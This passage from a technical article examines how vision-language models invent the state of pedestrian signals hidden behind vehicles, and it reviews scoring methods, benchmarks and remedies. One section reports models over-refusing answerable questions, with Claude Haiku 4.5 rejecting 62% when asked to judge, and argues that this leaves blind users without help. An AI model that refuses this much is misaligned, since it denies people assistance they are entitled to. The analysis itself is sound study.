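| None | 100 (8 wrong) | 100 (20 wrong) | 100% | 14.0% | 54.0% |

The usual definition of risk counts only false answers as errors, so a lucky guess about a hidden signal counts as a success. Counting these guesses as errors raises the risk in the second row from about one answer in 11 to one in three. Half of the signals are hidden, so any coverage above 50% must include confabulations.

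The curve also depends on where the confidence values come from. If a service doesn't reveal the model's probabilities, a researcher can ask the same question several times and use how often the answers agree as the confidence value. This works badly for occlusion traps, because a model with a strong scene prior may answer "walk" ten times out of ten even when no lamp is visible.

### What each mistake costs

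PECS and the risk-coverage curve give a false "walk" the same weight as a false "don't walk". A cost-weighted score separates them. With the penalties from the earlier example, 50 for a false "walk" and 1 for a needless wait, the average cost is

(50 × false "walk" answers + false "don't walk" answers + abstentions while "walk" was lit) / number of items

Suppose two models each misread 10 of 100 visible signals. One gives 8 false "walk" answers and 2 false "don't walk" answers, for an average penalty of 4.02. The other gives 2 false "walk" answers and 8 false "don't walk" answers, for an average penalty of 1.08. On the hidden signals, the model in the first table gives 14 false "walk" answers and abstains needlessly 24 times. Its average penalty is 7.24, compared with 0.80 if it had abstained every time.

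But a model that answers "don't walk" to everything would also get a penalty of 0.80, on visible and hidden signals alike. That is lower than the penalty of 1.00 for a model that reads 98 of 100 visible signals correctly and gives two false "walk" answers. The score therefore has to appear next to accuracy on visible signals, or a useless model can rank above a useful one.

The ratio of 50 to 1 is also a judgement about harm, which test results can't supply. A model with 2 false "walk" answers and 40 false "don't walk" answers is better than one with 4 of each only if a false "walk" is more than 18 times as bad as a false "don't walk". A researcher should report whether the models' ranking changes across a range of plausible ratios.

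#### Errors that cause collisions in simulation

A simulator can show how often different errors in automated driving end in a crash. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) simulated an automated car that had to cross a one-way street with no signals by finding a gap between five vehicles that had priority. The researchers altered the information that the car's perception system passed to its control program, then compared 9,661 altered runs with 8,695 normal ones.

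| Error | What the control program received | Odds of a collision, relative to normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | A list with one real vehicle missing | 5.20 |
| Blind region | No vehicles from a sector 40° to 60° wide | 4.92 |
| Angular drift | Positions rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.52 |
| Phantom | A vehicle that did not exist | 2.23 |
| Latency | Information 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.81 |
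| Linear drift | Wrong distances to the junction | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

About 1% of normal runs ended in a collision, so five times the odds means a collision in roughly one run in 20. Leaving out real vehicles was the most dangerous error, which supports a heavy penalty for reporting occupied space as clear. But inventing a vehicle also doubled the odds of a collision. A false report of an obstacle or a red light may therefore do more harm to a moving car than a needless wait does to a pedestrian.

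The effect of an error also depended on the scene. Hiding or inventing the first vehicle in the line raised the odds about sixfold, while doing so with the third cut them to about a quarter. Rotating positions by 25° to the right multiplied the odds by seven, but no rotation to the left had a clear effect. A single penalty per error type is therefore a rough average.

The odds probably understate how dangerous an error is when it occurs. In half of the altered conditions, a single random draw at the start of each run determined whether the simulator introduced the error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. On average, only about 18% of those runs contained an error.

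This also casts doubt on Nascimento and colleagues' finding that the altered runs reduced the car's average closest distance to another vehicle, which was 8.62 m in normal runs. In the conditions with a single draw, the reduction was 1.73 m. If only 18% of those runs contained an error and nothing else differed, the average distance in the runs with an error would have had to shrink by about 9.5 m, which is impossible because it is more than the normal average. Something else must have differed between the normal and altered runs. That difference seems to have had little effect on collisions, since the odds of a collision were not clearly different from normal when the probability of an error was 1% or 5%.

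The study did not use a VLM, and its scene had no signals or pedestrians. Its blind region is most like a view blocked by a parked van, because the control program treated the missing sector as empty road. The results therefore give some idea of the consequences of that mistake, but not of how often a VLM makes it.

### No failures in 150 items

A model can pass every item on a small test and still have a substantial failure rate. If it fails on a share *p* of scenes, the chance that it passes all 150 independent items is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is 1.98%, so a test with no failures shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 2%. Dividing 3 by the number of items gives a quick approximation of this upper bound. A single failure would raise the bound to about 3%.

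That is barely low enough to be useful to a pedestrian, since answering "walk" was better than abstaining only when the chance of error was below about 2%. Showing that a model fails in fewer than one scene in 1,000 would take about 3,000 items without a failure.

As in the context-swap test, repeated images of one crossing add less information than images of different crossings. With ten images from each of 15 crossings and the same correlation of 0.2, the 150 images would be worth about 54 independent ones, and the bound would rise to 5.4%. The bound also applies only to scenes like those in the test. If every image showed a white van in daylight, the result would not establish how often the model fails with a bus at night.

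### A score for lists of objects

Carmakers need to compare models before putting them in vehicles. For this purpose, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, propose a normalised hallucination ratio. The model lists the cars, pedestrians, traffic lights and other relevant objects in an image, and a program compares its list, L, with a list made by people, G:

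ratio = (|L \ G| + |G \ L|) / |G ∪ L|

L \ G contains the objects that only the model listed, G \ L contains those that only the people listed, and G ∪ L contains everything on either list. Repeated objects count separately. Suppose the people list two cars and a red light, and the model lists one car and a green light. The model has invented a green light and missed a car and a red light. These are three of the four objects in G ∪ L, so the ratio is 3/4.

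They tested three models on 1,000 daytime images from Boston, taken by a car's front camera.

| Model | Lists with no errors | Average ratio | Invented objects | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7.8% | 73.30% | 1,418 | 2,862 |
| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 50.78% | 154 | 2,123 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 28.7% | 41.03% | 252 | 1,591 |

All three models are old, but the separate counts are still informative. GPT-4.5-preview had the best ratio but invented more objects than GPT-4o. The ratio alone doesn't show this because it weights every error equally. Reporting a red light as green counts as two errors, the same as missing a parked car and inventing a bicycle.

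The rules exclude hidden states from the test. The model may list only objects that are clearly visible, and a traffic light only if its colour can be distinguished. If a van covered the lamps, the correct list would contain no light. If a model added "traffic light green", the ratio would count it as one invented object, without distinguishing it from any other. The format also gives the model no way to report that a light is present but hidden. If a lorry blocks the view, the correct list contains the lorry and nothing behind it, just as it would if the road beyond were empty.

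### Asking which camera has the evidence

Another approach is to ask the model where its evidence is. *Where Does the Answer Come From?* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 122 questions about possible conflicts between road users in 73 driving scenes. Each scene had images from six cameras around the car. The models had to answer each question and choose the camera that best supported an answer, or "none". The table shows the multiple-choice results for the four models that chose the right camera most often.

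| Model | Chose the right camera | Correct answer when given the right image | Right camera and correct answer together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.6% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 86.9% | 66.9% |
| Gemini | 74.1% | 89.3% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.6% | 66.4% | 43.5% |

The camera scores are less impressive than they look. The results by region imply that the best view was at the front for 88 of the 122 questions. If "front" means a single camera, a model that always chose it would have scored 72%. Claude chose correctly on 97% of the questions where the best view was at the front, but on only 46% of those where it was at the side.

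Wang and colleagues also count 192 cases, out of 732, in which a model chose the wrong camera but answered correctly, and interpret them as answers without proper grounding. But the model chose a camera from all six images in one run, and answered the question in another, after the researchers had given it the right image. These cases therefore don't show that a model reached the right answer from the wrong image.

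The questions most relevant to hidden states are the few that could not be answered from any camera. The text reports five of these, but the percentages imply six. Claude and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each chose "none" on one of them, and the other four models never did. Even a perfect score would have been weak evidence, because a model that passed all six could still have a failure rate of up to 39%.

The model's choice of camera is also too coarse a test for occlusion traps. A model asked about the signal behind the van could correctly choose the front camera, which shows the pole and the van, and still invent the signal's colour. The program that proposed the right camera counted a road user as visible if its outline fell within the image, even if something stood in front of it, and people then checked the proposals by eye. A test for hidden signals could ask the model to mark the lamps in the image,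 with "not visible" as an option.

### When human and model judges disagree

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer, but free text needs a judge. Pramono and colleagues used three language models to judge abstentions, and all three agreed on 95.5% of responses to the blocked videos. This shows that the models applied the instructions consistently, but they could still share a mistake. The study's human check covered a different judge, the one that classified confabulations, so it does not rule this out.

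Some of the instructions would cause problems in a signal test. A response that hedges but commits to an answer counts as an answer, so "the van hides it, but it's probably 'walk'" could count as a failure even though it is a labelled inference. Answering "neither" to a two-option question counts as an abstention, but for a signal it could be a claim that both lamps are off. A separate correctness judge accepts the right answer even from a response that calls the question unanswerable, so the same response could count as both correct and a false abstention.

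In that check of 100 confabulations, the two researchers agreed on 93.8% of their decisions, and the judge's accuracy measured against those decisions was 93.1%. But the judge found only 5 of the 13 responses that said the outcome was impossible to determine and then gave one anyway. Its accuracy on that category was still 92%, because most responses didn't belong to it.

Suppose a judge recognises 90% of real abstentions and mistakes 5% of answers for abstentions. For the model in the first table, measured abstention recall would be 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 30.5%, close to the true 30%. Measured false abstention would be 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.05, or 8.4%, about twice the true 4%. If accuracy stayed the same, PECS would fall from 0.234 to 0.199. These errors multiply the difference between the two rates by 0.90 − 0.05, or 0.85, whatever the true rates are. A judge that is worse at recognising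 one model's way of abstaining could lower that model's score more than the others' and change the ranking.

Mahawatta Dona and colleagues found a much larger disagreement when they used a model to check answers without access to the human labels. LLaVA listed the objects in each image five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the other four lists supported the first. In the first of two runs, the check passed 62 lists, 57 of them correct, but rejected 633 that the researchers counted as correct. These figures imply 690 correct lists, but the main results give LLaVA only 78 without errors on the same 1,000 images. The researchers do not explain the difference, so the size of the disagreement is uncertain.

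Human labels need checking too. In the same study, two people each labelled half of the images, then checked each other's work and agreed on every label. Checking an existing label is easier than producing one, and the second person may overlook the same half-hidden object. For a signal test, two people should separately label a sample of responses without seeing the judge's decisions. If the judge recognises about 90% of abstentions, the sample needs roughly 140 real abstentions to measure that rate to within five percentage points.

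## What reduces the failure

### Asking first whether the lamps are visible

The easiest remedy is to change only the question. Software first asks the model whether the lamps of the pedestrian signal are visible, and asks what they show only if the answer is yes. Both questions allow "cannot determine" as a reply. Zhang and colleagues found that a model may detect that an object is hidden and answer anyway, so the two questions are worth separating.

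He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, measured how much a separate first question can help. Their benchmark, VAD-R, contains questions about unedited photographs, half of them unanswerable. In 44% of the unanswerable cases, the relevant detail is blocked or otherwise not visible. They tested 11 models on 300 questions in two ways, either asking the question alone or asking whether a viewer could reliably answer it from the image, yes or no.

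When asked only the question, the eight open models abstained on 11.4% of the unanswerable items on average, and the three commercial models on 16.3%. When asked to judge whether the question could be answered, the open models identified 78.0% of these items as unanswerable and the commercial models 94.9%. But the open models also rejected 22.8% of the answerable questions and the commercial models 31.6%, almost all of which they had attempted before.

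One group of questions covers colour, texture, shape and fine-grained visual states, so it is the closest to a question about a signal. The table gives five models' results on this group. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Model | Abstained when given only the question | Recognised as unanswerable when asked to judge | Answerable questions wrongly rejected when asked to judge |
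|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.4% | 66.7% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.2% | 92.9% | 14.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 95.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21.4% | 69.0% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.0% | 97.6% | 14.3% |

Each percentage comes from only 42 questions. The score for Qwen3.6-27B is also inflated, because He and Chen used that model to check the unanswerable questions and kept only those it confidently accepted. GPT-5.4-mini was not used to build the benchmark and still improved greatly.

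When hidden signals are rare, most of a model's rejections can be wrong even if it rejects few answerable questions. Across all of VAD-R, GPT-5.4-mini recognised 89.4% of unanswerable questions and rejected 9.9% of answerable ones. If a van hid the lamps in 50 of 1,000 photographs, a model with those rates would reject about 45 questions about hidden lamps and 94 about visible ones, so about two-thirds of its rejections would be wrong. That share would be smaller if clear photographs of signals are easier to judge than the questions in VAD-R, as they may be.

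Telling the model in the original question that it may abstain is simpler than asking a separate question, and it avoids a second call. On the blocked TRAPSBench videos, this worked well for GPT-5 but not for Qwen3-VL-8B. A separate question gives software a plain yes or no to act on, so it doesn't have to interpret a hedged answer.

### Training a model to decide before it answers

He and Chen also used VAD-R to train two small models. They first had a large model write questions about photographs and explain why each could or could not be answered. They then removed questions whose wording gave the answer away, because a model trained on them could learn to ignore the images. In an older benchmark they examined, a classifier that never saw the images could identify one type of unanswerable question with 99.84% accuracy.

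After the removals and the check by Qwen3.6-27B, 926 of 4,066 candidate unanswerable questions remained. An equal number of answerable questions was then added. A human reviewer checked a sample of 100 labels and confirmed 93. The training set had 1,226 of these questions and 3,406 from other sources, including 1,703 unanswerable questions about photographs taken by blind people.

Their method, Rep2Act, builds on a cognitive failure like those in TRAPSBench. A linear probe could separate answerable from unanswerable questions well in the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, although the model abstained on only 13.3% of the unanswerable ones. Rep2Act tries to make that internal distinction control the reply:

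1. A small classifier reads the activations in the model's later layers and estimates whether the question is answerable.
2. The model learns to begin its reply with A for answerable or U for unanswerable.
3. Further training makes the explanation and answer agree with that letter. It compares how likely the reference reply is after the correct letter and after the wrong one, and penalises the model if the difference is too small.
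4. In use, software combines the classifier's estimate with the model's own probability for each letter. It inserts the more likely letter, and the model writes the rest of the reply.

For the second step, let *v*(A) and *v*(U) be the model's raw scores for the two letters. The training penalty is

max(0, 1 − s × [v(A) − v(U)])

where *s* is +1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one. The penalty disappears only when the correct letter leads by at least 1, so a narrow lead still costs something.

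On the test questions, the trained 3-billion-parameter model chose correctly between answering and abstaining 86.33% of the time, up from 56.67% before training. It abstained on 86.0% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 13.3% of the answerable ones, all of which it had answered before training. Models given ordinary fine-tuning with detailed explanations abstained on 63% to 65% of unanswerable questions and 8% to 12% of answerable ones. Rep2Act therefore produced many more correct abstentions than ordinary fine-tuning, and slightly more false ones.

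A larger model may not need this training. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 88.67% with Rep2Act, while GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.8-27B reached 89.7% without it when asked to judge. Training makes more sense for a small model running on a vehicle's own hardware, especially since the trained model gives the decision and the answer in one reply.

Outside VAD-R, the gains were small. On two other tests of unanswerable questions, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy at choosing whether to answer rose from 53.27% to 56.84% (TUBench) and from 50.64% to 55.38% (UNK-VQA). A model that always abstained would score about 53.8% on UNK-VQA.

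He and Chen also report a much larger improvement under TUBench's own scoring, where the average F1 for unanswerable questions rose from 29.6 to 53.3, slightly above GPT-4o and slightly below GPT-4o mini. The improvement came entirely from questions about code, geometry and tables. On the remaining subset of general visual questions, F1 fell from 69.1 to 68.6 and accuracy from 71.4% to 68.2%. Those questions are probably the most similar to questions about a street, so the results give little reason to expect the training to help with hidden signals.

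The training did little harm to ordinary visual question answering, lowering scores on POPE and two other standard tests by at most 0.64 points. The false abstentions in VAD-R may therefore come mainly from questions that are hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues' gains from fine-tuning also came from familiar kinds of scene. A developer who wanted reliable abstention at crossings would have to train on blocked and clear views of signals, then test on crossings in other places.

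### Suppressing words that come from expectation

Visual contrastive decoding changes how a model chooses each word and needs no training. At every step, the model scores the possible next words twice, once with the intact image and once with a degraded copy. The method combines the two raw scores, ℓ, for each word *y*:

score(y) = (1 + α) × ℓ(y | intact) − α × ℓ(y | degraded)

The constant α sets the strength of the contrast. A word that remains likely after the image has lost its detail probably comes from the model's prior expectations, so the subtraction lowers its score. A second rule removes any word whose original probability is less than a fraction β of the most likely word's, which prevents the subtraction from promoting implausible words.

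The original method degrades the image with random noise. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) instead covers the most prominent objects. It finds them with DINO, a vision model that was trained on unlabelled images and whose attention tends to fall on objects. By default, it replaces 80% of the picture with the picture's average colour.

On the hardest part of POPE, this method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 77.4% to 81.9%, compared with 79.4% for the noise version. It raised Qwen-VL's accuracy from 81.1% to 82.9%, compared with 81.6% for noise. Both models are old. Contrastive decoding already needs a second calculation for every word, and this method adds one pass through DINO. Chen and colleagues warn that it may cover too much or too little in cluttered scenes, which would include most busy streets.

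Every POPE question has a correct yes-or-no answer, so suppressing one reply favours the other, which may be right. When a van hides the lamps, the image supports neither "walk" nor "don't walk". An invented example, which treats each reply as a single word and sets α to 1, shows what the formula does in this case.

| Effect of degrading the image | Probabilities with the degraded image: "walk" / "don't walk" / "I can't tell" | Result after contrast |
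|---|---|---|
| The expectation stays the same | 70% / 25% / 5% | 70% / 25% / 5% |
| The expectation gets stronger | 85% / 12% / 3% | 49% / 44% / 7% |
| The expectation gets weaker | 50% / 40% / 10% | 84% / 13% / 2% |

The probabilities with the intact image are 70%, 25% and 5% in every row. The method was designed for the situation in the second row. There it suppresses "walk", but nearly all the lost probability goes to "don't walk", which is just as unsupported. If β is 0.1, the second rule also removes every reply with an original probability below 7%, including "I can't tell".

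In the last row, covering the stopped cars removes the reason to expect "walk", so that reply appears to depend on the image and the contrast makes it more likely. The object-aligned version could easily have this effect, since cars are prominent objects. Noise carries a different risk, because heavy noise made two of the models that Lan and colleagues tested much more likely to abstain. If it does so in the degraded copy, subtracting that copy's scores makes abstention less likely in the final answer.

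Contrastive decoding suppresses words that come from expectation, but that is not enough to produce an abstention. Abstention gains on "walk" only if the intact image favours abstention more strongly than the degraded image does. That could happen if the model treats the visible van as a reason to abstain, but the method does not ensure it. He and Chen tried to detect unanswerable questions by measuring how far noise lowered the probability of a model's answer. Their accuracy was 50.3% with one model and 46.3% with the other, where guessing gives 50%. When they asked for the number on a billboard too distant to read, contrastive decoding produced "6".

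Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *HALMES* that applying the contrast to every word can also spoil correct answers. Their system applies it only when patterns in the model's attention suggest that the model is about to invent something. They trained the detector on text leading up to real and invented object names. It may therefore miss an error like "the pedestrian signal shows 'walk'", where the signal is real and only its state is unsupported.

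### Looking again at the same image

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, use a filter that lets a claim through only if its score reaches a threshold. The score is the average log-probability of the claim's words given the image, minus the same average given a black image. They use claims already labelled true or false to choose the lowest threshold that keeps a statistical upper bound on the share of false claims within a limit.

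A model must abstain often to keep false claims rare. In a set of 1,440 claims about whether objects were present, half of them true, LLaVA-1.5 could assert only 18% while keeping no more than 5% of its assertions false. With a statistical guarantee, tested on 3,000 other claims, it could assert 14%.

Some rejected claims are true but concern small objects. For borderline claims, Xu and colleagues therefore zoom in on five parts of the image and keep the highest score. The table gives the share of claims that the filter could assert with a guarantee.

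| Limit on false claims | Filter alone | With further looking |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 6% |
| 10% | 23% | 32% |
| 20% | 28% | 42% |

Further looking helps at the looser limits but not at 5%. The fall at 5% occurs because choosing among more possible settings requires a stricter statistical correction. With the same correction, the filter alone could assert 4%.

The threshold also has to be set again after adding the zoomed views, because keeping the highest of several scores can raise the scores of false claims as well as true ones. With the old threshold, the system asserted 47% of claims but exceeded the 5% limit in all 300 random divisions of the data.

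Zooming could help with a distant signal whose lamps cover only a few pixels. It can't help when the signal is behind the van, because every crop comes from the same photograph, which doesn't show the lamps. Xu and colleagues also found that the score for colour claims was close to chance, so the filter could not let any of them through. Blocking them all is safe, but it would make the filter useless for reading signals even in plain view, at least with the models they tested.

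Comparison with a black image can also fail in an occlusion trap because it only measures whether a claim depends on the picture. A model may infer "walk" from the stopped cars, in which case the claim depends on the picture even though the signal is hidden. The researchers also tried covering only the object in question. For 67% of true claims, this reduced the claim's probability more than covering an irrelevant area of the same size. The same comparison could suit a hidden signal, since covering the part of the van in front of the lamps should make no difference to a claim about them. However, the researchers did not test hidden states, and 67% is too low to rely on the comparison alone.

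The guarantee is also an average. If 1,000 claims pass the filter at a 5% error limit, about 50 may be false, and all 50 could be about hidden signals. The guarantee holds only for claims drawn from the same mix as those used to set the threshold. A 5% error rate is also more than twice what the pedestrian in the earlier example could accept.

### A real second view and a generated one

A photograph from one step to the side may show the lamps that the first one missed. An image generator can also produce a picture of the scene from that position, but the two pictures are very different as evidence. Let *g* be the generated view. The generator makes it from the original photograph and random numbers, with no access to the lamps, so in the earlier notation

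P(s | x, c, g) = P(s | x, c) = P(s | c)

The generated view does not change the probability of "walk", which is still the scene prior. A system that relies on the generated lamps is sampling from that prior, which in the earlier example produced more errors than always answering "walk". A real view of the lamps would show whether the signal is "walk".

Generated views can still help a system that makes poor use of its first image. In *LIBERO-Occ*, the best existing robot model completed 57.10% of the simulated tasks with one partly blocked camera. The model that generated a second view completed 65.05%, and 74.00% when given the real one. The existing models depended even more on the real second view. Removing it lowered their completion rates by 22 to 46 percentage points in the blocked scenes, compared with 2 to 8 in the original scenes.

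The robot tasks are a favourable test of view generation because the benchmark excludes scenes in which the target is almost completely hidden. Even so, success with the generated view was only 35.43% when both the object and its destination were partly hidden. The researchers acknowledge that the model's learned visual prior limits what it can generate, especially when the first view contains little evidence. When a signal lamp is hidden, the first view contains no evidence of its state.

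A real second view must be recent and show the lamps, so the system should check visibility again before it queries the signal's state.

### A visibility check outside the model

A separate program can block claims about hidden states even when the VLM makes them confidently. A possible check for signals has four steps:

1. Find where the signal should be, from a map, earlier frames or the visible pole top.
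2. Work out which pixels the lamps would occupy.
3. Determine what occupies those pixels, using a depth sensor or a program that outlines objects.
4. Pass on a claim about the signal's state only if enough of the lamps is visible, or if the image contains other accepted evidence, such as a second signal for the same crossing.

Suppose the signal in the van scene is 20 m from the camera and the van is 8 m away. The lamps should fill about 150 pixels below the pole top. The depth sensor measures 8 m at every one of those pixels, so the van is the nearest surface there and the visibility ratio of the lamps is 0. The program replaces "the signal shows 'walk'" with "there is a pedestrian signal, but a van hides its lamps".

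The invented model in the scoring example had an average penalty of 7.24 on hidden signals. Suppose the check detects 95% of those signals, whatever the model answers. The 14 false "walk" answers would fall to an average of 0.7, and the average penalty would fall to about 1.12, compared with 0.80 for abstaining every time. If the check also wrongly blocked 3% of visible signals, the user would lose those readings.

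These figures are illustrative, not measured. A real check could fail if the map is out of date or the program mistakes another post for the signal pole. A phone without a depth sensor would have to estimate distance from the photograph, which adds another source of error. The check also doesn't catch a misread lamp that is in plain view. Its main advantage is that it does not use the scene prior, so its result stays the same even if the model confidently answers "walk" ten times.

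### Planning for space that may be occupied

Occlusion-aware motion planners commonly assume that a pedestrian or vehicle could emerge from the edge of each area hidden from the car's sensors, and choose a path and speed that would still allow the car to stop. They drop this assumption for an area once the sensors show that it is empty.

The table gives the highest speed at which a car with the same braking as before could be travelling when its camera first sees the child beyond the parked van and still stop before reaching the child. The last column assumes the car holds that speed along a 60 m row of parked vehicles.

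| Gap between camera and van | Reaction time | Child first visible | Highest speed | Time to pass the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1 s | 2 m ahead | 6 km/h | 34 s |
| 1.5 m | 0.3 s | 2 m ahead | 13 km/h | 17 s |
| 3 m | 1 s | 3.5 m ahead | 10 km/h | 21 s |
| 3 m | 0.3 s | 3.5 m ahead | 19 km/h | 12 s |

At 30 km/h, the car would pass the row in about 7 seconds. The safe speeds should be lower still, because the front bumper is ahead of the camera. But the car can recover much of the lost time by reacting faster and keeping further from the parked vehicles, so it isn't limited to choosing between 30 km/h and walking pace.

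Suppose the car is approaching the crossing with the van and the hidden signal. The visibility check sends the planner "pedestrian signal present, state unknown", so the planner has to choose a speed that is safe whether or not pedestrians have a green light. Separately, the planner places an imaginary pedestrian at the front corner of the van. The car slows, and as it draws level with that corner, its camera can see the kerb and perhaps the signal's lamps. The car can then speed up if the way is clear, or stop.

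This protects people only if the planner computes the hidden areas from geometry. If it relied instead on the VLM's output that the road was clear, a single confabulation could make it stop allowing for a hidden pedestrian, and it would then have no reason to slow down. A blind person using a phone has no planner, so the visibility check has to give them something they can act on.

### Tests on street scenes

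The studies by He and Chen, by Xu and colleagues, and by Chen and colleagues used general photographs, including some outdoor scenes, but did not report separate results for streets. *LIBERO-Occ* used simulated objects for a robot to move. None of the four studies tested a remedy on a signal hidden by a vehicle.

Some direct evidence from street scenes supports training, since fine-tuning helped Chahe and colleagues' models identify hidden road users. The system that gives a car a real second view of the street by querying another vehicle about a blind spot is supported by a few case studies. The reconstructed scenes with emerging pedestrians could be used to test motion planning.

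### When caution leaves the user stranded

A system that always abstains makes no false claims about signals, but it doesn't help a blind pedestrian cross the road. Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained too often when asked to judge, rejecting 62% of the answerable questions in VAD-R. A user who gets that many unnecessary refusals may stop using the system or learn to ignore its warnings.

The earlier example treated abstention as a needless wait, with a penalty of at most 1. That is too low if the user gives up on the phone and crosses by another method. Suppose this method leads them to cross on "don't walk" 5% of the time. With a penalty of 50 for each such mistake, the average penalty for abstaining is 2.5, and answering is better whenever the model's chance of a false "walk" is below 5%. The objection therefore justifies a less cautious threshold than the original 2%, but not answering "walk" with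 the lamps hidden, which was wrong 20% of the time. That answer would be better only if the user's other method failed even more often.

A system's reply when it abstains can also help the user choose a better next step. He and Chen tested a method that detected unanswerable questions from the model's scores for its first word, then had the model continue a prewritten apology. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the method chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.33% of the time, but only 26.00% of the replies had correct content. One reply described a billboard as absent when it was too far away to read.

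A pedestrian who hears "there is no signal here" may leave a crossing that has one. A model can also abstain by saying "A van hides the signal. Take a step to the left and try again, or feel for the cone under the push-button unit," which gives the pedestrian a way to find out whether they can cross.
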